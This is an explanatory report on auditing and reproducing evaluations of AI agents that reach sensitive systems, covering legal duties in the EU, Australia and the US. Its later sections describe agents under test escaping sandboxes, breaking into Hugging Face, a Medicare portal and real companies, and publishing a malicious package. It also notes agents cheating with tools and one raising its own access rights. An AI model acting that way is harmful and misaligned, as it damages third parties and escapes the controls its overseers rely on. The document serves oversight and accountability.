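# Auditable and reproducible evaluation of AI agents with access to sensitive systems

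## What it means to evaluate an agent that can reach sensitive systems

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as write text. Organisations now connect agents to medical records, mailboxes, payment systems and the servers behind live services. These systems are sensitive, meaning that their misuse harms people or organisations. Evaluating such an agent means giving it tasks under known conditions and judging what it does. The evaluation is auditable if someone other than the tester can check what happened from the records, and reproducible if someone else can run the same test and compare the results.

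### Model, harness, tools and permissions

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To open a database, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. The formula "agent = model + harness" caught on among engineers in early 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents. A tool call is a request the agent makes to another program through the harness, such as to query a database or send an email.

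Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components. The sandbox and the permission model do the most to keep an agent away from things it should not touch. The sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and machines the agent can reach. The permission model governs what the agent may do inside that boundary, by sorting actions into those it may take alone, those that need a person's approval and those that are forbidden. The two can fail separately. An agent in a sound sandbox can still delete a file it had no authority to delete, and approval rules cannot stop a process that has escaped the sandbox.

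The harness also affects how well a model performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a programming benchmark on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. There were only 50 tasks and the comparison did not equalise computing effort, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. But the direction of the difference still matters to buyers who rely on test results, because a score applies to a model in a particular harness, and putting the same model into a different one creates an untested combination.

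### One run, from request to sent email

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to look up a patient's latest kidney results and email a summary to a specialist. One attempt at this task, from start to finish, is a run.

| Step | What happens | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The doctor types the instruction | The text, the doctor's login and the time, in the harness's log |
| Set-up | The harness adds standing instructions, a list of tools and the permission rules | The exact configuration, if someone has arranged to save it |
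| Lookup | The model asks for the results and the harness passes the request to the record server | A tool call in the transcript, and an entry in the server's own access log |
| Result | The server returns the data and the harness feeds it to the model | A copy of the patient's data in the transcript |
| Draft | The model writes a summary and proposes to send it | The draft, often with some written reasoning |
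| Approval | The harness holds the email until the doctor agrees | The doctor's name, the time and (ideally) the exact text that the doctor saw |
| Sending | The mail server delivers the message | A mail log entry, and an email in someone else's inbox |
| Report | The agent tells the doctor that the summary has gone out | A sentence, which may be false |

The transcript records the whole run, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. The harness produces it, and it now contains medical data, so it needs its own protection. Systems that the agent does not control write the access log and the mail log, so these logs are independent records and the natural place to look when someone doubts the transcript.

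Eight steps is short compared with the tasks in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), which take 27 tool calls on average. The benchmark has 100 tasks built from real consultations between doctors. Agents can search laboratory results and clinical notes, order medication, refer patients and send them messages.

### How this differs from testing a chatbot

A simple chatbot test consists of a prompt, a response and a rule for grading the response, and the grader needs nothing beyond that text. Most of the information needed to grade the clinic's agent is outside the prompt and response.

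Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent can write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Liu and colleagues grade orders on this principle. After the run, a script queries the record server to see whether the prescription is there, with the right drug and dose. (The scorer, the part that decides whether a run passed, can also be another model or a person, and for written notes it often has to be.)

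MedAgentBench, an earlier clinical benchmark, lacks that check. It never forwards the agent's orders to the record server. It confirms that the order is readable as data and then reports success to the agent. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent one order to the real server software at two addresses that agents had used in their runs. The server created the order at one address and returned an error at the other. MedAgentBench would have reported success to the agent in both cases.

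How an agent reaches an outcome matters too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. Suppose the agent had first tried to send a different email, been blocked by a policy check, and then reworded the message and obtained a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the lookup and the final email cannot tell whether the agent worked around the policy.

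In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) measured how consistent agents' decisions and tool calls were across repeated attempts at invented data-repair cases from finance. One agent reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Some of this variation is harmless, since two lookups can happen in either order, but some probably isn't. In a case about a negative trade price, all three attempts ended in "quarantine", but only one also called the tool that escalates the problem to a human.

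Anthropic's engineers advise against checking that an agent followed a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes the test's designers did not foresee. They generally prefer to grade what the agent produced. That seems right for judging usefulness, but it fails for rules about access, because an agent that opened three other patients' charts before finding the correct one can still send a flawless email. An evaluation can catch such violations by checking the agent's path for specific required or forbidden events and leaving the rest of the route open. Anthropic's sample task for a refund agent does this, with a grader that requires an identity check and caps the amount refunded.

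An agent's results can also vary between runs. The best agent that Liu and colleagues tested in May 2026 completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three of three attempts. Newer models would likely score higher, but a single-attempt score would still hide any such gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave agents identical patient tasks five times each and compared the orders they placed. With one model at its more random setting, the orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. On 22 of those tasks, the benchmark returned the same failing verdict every time. The models were small, open and compressed to run on a clinic's own hardware, and Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that the rates do not generalise. Their result does show that an agent's actions can change between runs without changing its pass/fail score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*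 (2026) notes that varying action sequences complicate compliance checks and change the ways in which an agent can fail.

Finally, the test itself can do damage, because an agent can send a harmful email to a real recipient, while a chatbot's bad answer stays in the tester's files. Testers therefore work in sandboxes, but these do not always contain the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal security tests and compromised other organisations' systems. Precautions can also make a test less realistic. MedAgentBench does not send writes to its server, partly because restarting the server takes about 90 seconds, and this choice leads to the false success messages. Test results can also be misleading because agents can use their tools to cheat, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found.

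### Accountability, auditability and auditing

In the clinic example, the specialist writes the next day that the summary contained another patient's results. Someone now has to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who is responsible.

Nian and colleagues call the ability to answer the last two questions accountability. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to answer them. To audit an agent, a person reconstructs its behaviour from that evidence, compares it with the rules and assigns responsibility. The system has to be auditable before anything goes wrong, because details that nobody recorded can't be recovered later.

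Even an accurate log may not show whether an agent had the authority to do what it did. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent raises its own access rights while tuning a system's performance. Auditors later ask why a service account had extra privileges for 30 minutes. They find no ticket or human approval, only an accurate log entry to the effect that the agent needed the permission to complete its task.

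An audit trail is a set of records from which someone else can later establish what an agent did, under whose authority and under which rules. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that the records should be chronological and tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. They designed their trail to cover a model's life from training to deployment, but the requirement also applies to a single run.

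Auditors can examine evaluations as well as accidents. If a vendor reports that its agent passed 200 test runs, an auditor may want to know whether all 200 took place, whether the vendor left out any others, and whether the tested agent is the one the clinic bought.

### Replay, rerun and replication

People use the terms "replay", "rerun" and "replication" loosely. Here, a replay means reading through the record of a run, without executing anything, to find out what happened. A rerun means executing the same setup again to find out whether the behaviour recurs, and how often. A replication means testing the same finding with a new setup, such as another team's tasks and harness, to find out whether the finding depends on the details of the first test.

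A replay could show that the clinic's agent opened the wrong chart. In fifty reruns, it might repeat the mistake twice or not at all. A replication at another hospital with different software would help distinguish a weakness in the agent from a quirk of the clinic's records.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) writes in *NovaFabric* that running an agent again "is a new experiment, not a reproduction." A clean rerun is therefore no evidence that the original run was clean. *Chronicle* (2026) gives several reasons why reruns seldom reproduce the original. Models can produce different output even with deliberate randomness turned off, tools read outside data that may have changed, and retries and routing alter how many times a step runs.

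Anyone rerunning the evaluation also needs to know what the original tester held fixed. If the agent queries live tools, a different result may come from the agent or from the data. If the tester supplies stored responses, the data can't be the cause, but the agent may ask for something the stored set doesn't contain.

Readers should check how each author uses these terms. Khatchadourian uses "replay" for what this report calls a rerun. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is close to a successful rerun. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so older computer science papers may use the two words in the opposite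 sense from newer ones.

### Tests before release, records during use

Developers and deployers can test an agent on thousands of tasks before release without affecting a real patient. The weakness of these tests is that the tester chooses the tasks. Rao, Keller and colleagues observe in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled environments. Anthropic warns that these tests create false confidence when they do not match real use. Monitoring after release captures real use, but it catches problems only after they have reached someone, and there is no answer key for grading live traffic.

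An auditor examining the dispute at the clinic needs both the records from the day itself and the results of earlier tests. The records can establish which chart the agent opened and what the doctor approved. The auditor needs the test results to establish whether the clinic had good reason to trust the agent, or whether it had already seen this failure in testing and went ahead anyway.

The two also have to be about the same agent. Gertler and colleagues point out that harnesses change between releases, between runs, and even within a run when an agent edits its own tools. If nobody recorded which configuration was in use at the time, even an excellent test report may describe a different system.

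### Who holds what

The evidence is usually spread across several parties. The developer trained the model and knows its versions and early test results. The deployer, here the clinic, chose the tools, granted the permissions and keeps the logs. A software vendor between the two often builds the harness. An evaluator designs and runs tests. An auditor checks whether a claim about the agent follows from the evidence, and should not have to rely on the evaluator's word. A regulator sets the duties and can demand proof that the others have met them.

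One organisation can fill several of these roles. Developers test their own models, and CAISI, a government body, runs evaluations itself. This is efficient, but the party with the best evidence is then often also the one with the most to lose from it. In the clinic's case, the deployer can show that the wrong results were sent outside the clinic, but perhaps not why the model mixed up two patients. The developer could investigate the model but may have no right to see either patient's chart, and the specialist has only the email. Settling such a case depends on who must produce the evidence, how someone who does not trust the producer can check it, and how much it can prove about untested runs.

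## How evaluation becomes a legal duty

Few laws mention AI agents by name. A duty to test an agent or keep records of what it does usually comes from the job it does, the size of its underlying model, the data it handles, the institution that runs it, or what its seller promised. The clinic's email agent could have several of these duties or almost none. Some of the most detailed rules are not yet in force, so which duties apply also depends on the date.

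### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its fullest testing duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already require an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose falls in an area listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

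Neither test depends on how much the agent can access. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can only read files, while an office assistant with full control of a mailbox may not be. Article 6 also exempts an Annex III system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory job, unless it profiles people. The clinic's agent is probably not high-risk as long as it only fetches results and drafts letters. If its vendor markets it as an aid to diagnosis, it may count as a medical device and become high-risk under Annex I.

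The rules for classifying AI systems are still changing. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises manufacturers to check again whether their systems count as safety components, because the definition has changed.

Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies that develop and supply a system. Article 9 requires them to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have already set. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Deployers have duties too, and Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that these can apply to deployers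 outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it.

The minimum retention period is much longer for test reports than for logs. Under Article 18, providers must keep the technical documentation, which includes the test reports, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A patient who discovers a mix-up a year later could therefore find a complete test report but no log from the day it happened, unless another law required the clinic to keep one. The Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes.

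For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own compliance. An outside body assesses products under Annex I and some biometric systems. In either case, national authorities can demand the documentation and logs. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Annex I systems have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. A vendor that calls its high-risk agent "AI Act compliant" in December 2026 can only mean that it has prepared early for these duties.

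### The largest models in the EU

A separate part of the Act already binds the developers of the most advanced models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", including by attacking it as an adversary would. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

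The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted it as a way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must prove compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security part, and Meta is not listed.

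That part, available in English as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the most detailed official description so far of what a good evaluation involves. It covers models and explicitly excludes the systems built from them. Appendix 3, on model evaluations, partly makes up for this by requiring developers to test a model with software and tools equivalent to those it is likely to have in use. Testing in a chat window alone would not be enough for a model that will run as an agent.

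Appendix 3 requires three qualities in an evaluation:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test setting. A developer might show it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of transcripts, and checks that the test questions did not leak into the training data.
- **External validity** means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The developer can document how the test environment differs from the real one.
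- **Reproducibility** means, in effect, that a rerun gives consistent results.

A developer can meet the reproducibility requirement without anyone having tried to rerun its evaluation. A successful rerun by an independent party is one way to meet it, but the developer may instead give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, enough data, code and documentation to attempt one. The lighter tests that developers run during training need not meet Appendix 3 at all.

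Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or they search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer can therefore comply with the Code and release a model that no outsider has tested. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is a long time for companies that release models every few months.

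The chapter sets a retention period of ten years after release for a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, and at least five years for records of serious incidents. The ten-year rule does not mention transcripts. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model led | First report due, after the developer learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
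| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must include a root cause analysis with the model's relevant inputs and outputs. Developers can only supply these if they were already saving them, and the Code's preamble warns that such information is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident.

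These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand information and access to models, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines have the same ceiling as those for high-risk systems.

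Early enforcement has been modest. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that the Commission has sent its first formal requests for information, which cover model security, outside testing and monitoring after release. She also reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not enforce it until three months later.

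Incidents like that one raise the harder question of how the law applies to models that haven't been released. The Commission considers that the duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing, because the Act regulates products and is built around the moment they reach the market. Withdrawal from sale, for example, does little about a model that is still in testing. Yet such a model can reach outside systems from a test, and it may have fewer safeguards than the released version.

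### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia has moved from voluntary guidance towards compulsory standards in under a year, partly because of a break-in by an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

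Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency opened the email a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

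According to OpenAI's email, the agent made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The Australian government was in a poor position to check, because it first heard of the breach 83 days later, in a message from the company responsible.

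Under the EU Code, the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. If this breach had been serious enough to qualify, and OpenAI's awareness dated from 12 August, a report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when the evidence was presumably unread in the company's own records, because the reporting period doesn't start until someone reads the transcripts and ​notices the model's involvement.

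The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory safety reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

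On the same day Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for AI companies, which So (2026) lists in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- permit independent assessment of their models
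- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as the standards change.

The regulator is still only a plan, although So describes it as already established. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Baker McKenzie expects the legislation to reach parliament in early 2027. The government has promised "significant" penalties without naming a figure, and has not said who may carry out an independent assessment or how long companies must keep the results.

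Australian government agencies already have testing rules for the agents they use themselves. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the government, has published an unusually specific addendum on agents. Agencies "must" test how an agent copes with unexpected inputs and whether it stays within its access controls. They must also check that it picks the right tool, passes the right values to it, and stores and retrieves information accurately. The clinic's mix-up could easily have been a wrong value passed to a tool, such as another patient's number. But the rules set no pass mark, retention period or penalty, and don't require an outside assessor, so an agency could comply without showing its tests to anyone else.

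### The United States

No US federal statute requires a developer to evaluate an agent before releasing it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026 describes the result as a de facto licensing system. A company under that kind of pressure may not feel free to refuse voluntary testing, but it has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

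Three proposals in Congress, none of them enacted, would write AI evaluation into law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

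State law goes further, though it mostly compels disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train the largest models, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, whose amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

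Both laws target disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a threshold far above the harm from a misdirected kidney result.

**Safety claims as advertising.** The rule most likely to apply to the clinic's vendor is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices and doesn't mention AI. Under the Commission's long-standing approach, a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product before making it. If the vendor advertises that "testing shows our agent never discloses the wrong patient's data", it must already have tests of suitable quality that show this. The Commission must show that the claim would matter to customers and that the vendor lacked the evidence, but it doesn't need to prove that the agent is unsafe.

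In 2025 the Commission applied this reasoning to Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but in an independent test the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The resulting order bars the company from making unsupported claims about accuracy and requires it to keep the evidence behind any new ones. Fines usually follow only if a company breaks such an order. This constrains vendors that advertise their test results, but a vendor can avoid the constraint if it doesn't test its product or make any claims about it.

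**Health records.** In the United States, the clinic would fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Its Security Rule requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in any system that holds electronic health information, whether a nurse or an agent opens the chart. The rule also requires periodic security evaluations, including after operational changes, and connecting an agent to the record server looks like such a change. Clinics must keep the required documentation for six years, though the rule sets no explicit period for raw access logs. The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule with fines. HIPAA comes closest to covering the clinic's problem today, but it focuses on protecting data and does not require anyone to measure how often an agent confuses two patients.

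**Banks.** For 15 years American bank regulators asked banks to have each important model checked by people who had not built it, and to keep monitoring it in use. This was guidance, but bank examiners enforced it, and it shaped how the whole financial industry tests models. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with a more flexible version that excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. The new guidance covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not an agent that can move money. General duties to run a bank safely still apply to the agent, but they give examiners much less to test it against.

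### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out the three bills in Congress and the executive order.

| Route | Who is bound | Evidence owed | Who checks | Kept for | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Test results, technical file, automatic logs | Often the provider itself; outside bodies for many products; national authorities | File 10 years; logs at least 6 months | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | Starts 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 |
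| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developers of the most advanced models | Evaluations, usually including outside ones; incident reports | AI Office | Under the Code, 10 years; incident records 5 years | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | In force; enforceable since 2 Aug 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the very largest models | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | State attorney general | 5 years for the full text of redacted documents | Up to $1m per violation | In force |
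| FTC Act, Section 5 | Businesses that make claims about products | A reasonable basis, held before the claim | FTC | No fixed period | An order, then fines for breaking it | In force |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Healthcare providers, insurers, contractors | Activity records, periodic security evaluations | Office for Civil Rights | Documentation 6 years | Fines | In force |
| US bank model guidance | Banks | Independent validation, monitoring | Bank examiners | No fixed period | None directly | Excludes AI agents |
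| Australian AI standards | Frontier AI companies | Independent assessment, incident reports, published framework | A new regulator | Not announced | "Significant" | Planned for 2027 |
| Australian standard for agencies | Government agencies that use agents | Tests of robustness, tools, environment and memory | The agency | Not stated | Not stated | Published |

Only two rows, the Australian standard and the bank guidance, mention agents specifically, and the second does so to exclude them.

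### Should evaluation be compulsory?

One argument for a legal duty is that developers hold the evidence. The Australian review notes that they have the best view of their models' capabilities, behaviour and emerging risks. They also have commercial reasons to move quickly and say little. Services Australia could not have asked OpenAI for the transcript of a run it didn't know about. When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what to disclose, when, and where to send it. A legal duty also protects careful companies, because competitors can no longer save money by skipping the tests.

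The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal testing can. But it concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. It says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, and it finds little agreement about which risks matter most.

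One objection to legal duties is that measurement is still immature. If a law makes a test score the condition for release, a bad test will block safe agents and approve dangerous ones, and companies will train their models to pass it. Supporters can reply that a law need not set a pass mark, and the EU Code mostly doesn't. It requires developers to explain their methods, show why the results are valid, and set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance. This avoids writing a poor test into law, but it lets each company set much of the standard it is judged by. The objection is strong against licensing by score but has little force against duties to keep records and report incidents, which require no theory of what makes an agent safe.

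A compliance certificate may give false assurance, leading a hospital to trust an agent it would otherwise have watched closely. A pass can mean little, as with the benchmark that returned the same verdict on runs with different medical orders. The usual remedy is to combine testing before release with monitoring afterwards, as the EU rules do, but a buyer will probably see only the certificate and not the monitoring data. Stating the exact configuration tested and the date on the certificate would help buyers tell when it no longer applied, but most of the rules above don't require this.

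Serious evaluation is expensive. It takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work, and developers may need to repeat parts of it when the model changes. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and backed calls for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. The standard reply is to aim the heaviest duties at the most capable models and let developers reuse earlier assessments, as the Code does. That works for a handful of rich developers, but less well for the clinic's vendor, which couldn't afford to test every combination of someone else's model, its own harness and each customer's permissions.

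**Trade secrets and security.** Appendix 3 may require developers to give evaluators a version of the model with few or no safeguards, along with details of its inner workings. A leak could harm people outside the company as well as the company itself. To reduce this risk, the Code provides for confidentiality agreements, security requirements for evaluators and edited public summaries. These measures seem adequate, since auditors and inspectors in other industries routinely handle sensitive material. However, the public has to trust the small group of people who have seen the evidence.

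Some opponents would rather rely on existing laws. In an interim report of August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails for AI, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. It preferred existing laws that apply to any technology, so as not to discourage innovation. The American rules on advertising and health records show that this can work up to a point, since both already apply to agents without needing to define them. But the advertising rule applies only if a company makes a claim, and the health rule only if health data is involved. Services Australia would not have learned of the breach of its portal through either rule.

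A new duty doesn't guarantee an answer either, as OpenAI's missing report to the EU shows. Enforcement depends on regulators having enough staff to notice what is missing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the necessary legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

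## Running the test without harming real systems

Anyone with a duty to test an agent has to run something that could do damage. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. All four cases arose in cybersecurity exercises, where an agent must break into a practice system, usually to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Developers use these exercises to learn how dangerous a model could be before they release it, so they tend to switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack, which leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it.

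### Anthropic's open connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own tests on 23 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. It notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

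The cause was the wrong assumption that the agents had no internet access. Anthropic's instructions told them they were in a simulation without it, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had noticed. The agents did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. The instructions also set no limits on where an agent could look for the flag.

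The three incidents took place in six runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The model then got into the infrastructure of a security company that had installed it.
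- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The affected organisations had not detected any of this, although the earliest runs dated from April. Anthropic therefore could not have relied on complaints to learn of it promptly.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. According to its later assessment, the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, leaving the task impossible. The model tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's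 harness blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime it broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first search, but Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, so finding them again shows little about how well the scan would catch a different kind of incident.

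Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had acted on false information. The later assessment found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of what happened inside the models.

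Anthropic has since changed how it runs tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave the sandbox. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. When the company checked recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found no agent that had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find that agents had exploited various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

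### OpenAI, Google and the UK institute

Isolation failed in OpenAI's cyber tests, but staff also had several chances to stop them. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents misused it to get online and leave messages for one another. One team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the test, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were online again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings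 and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it announced that it had revoked the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day. The two companies found the same credentials in their separate investigations.

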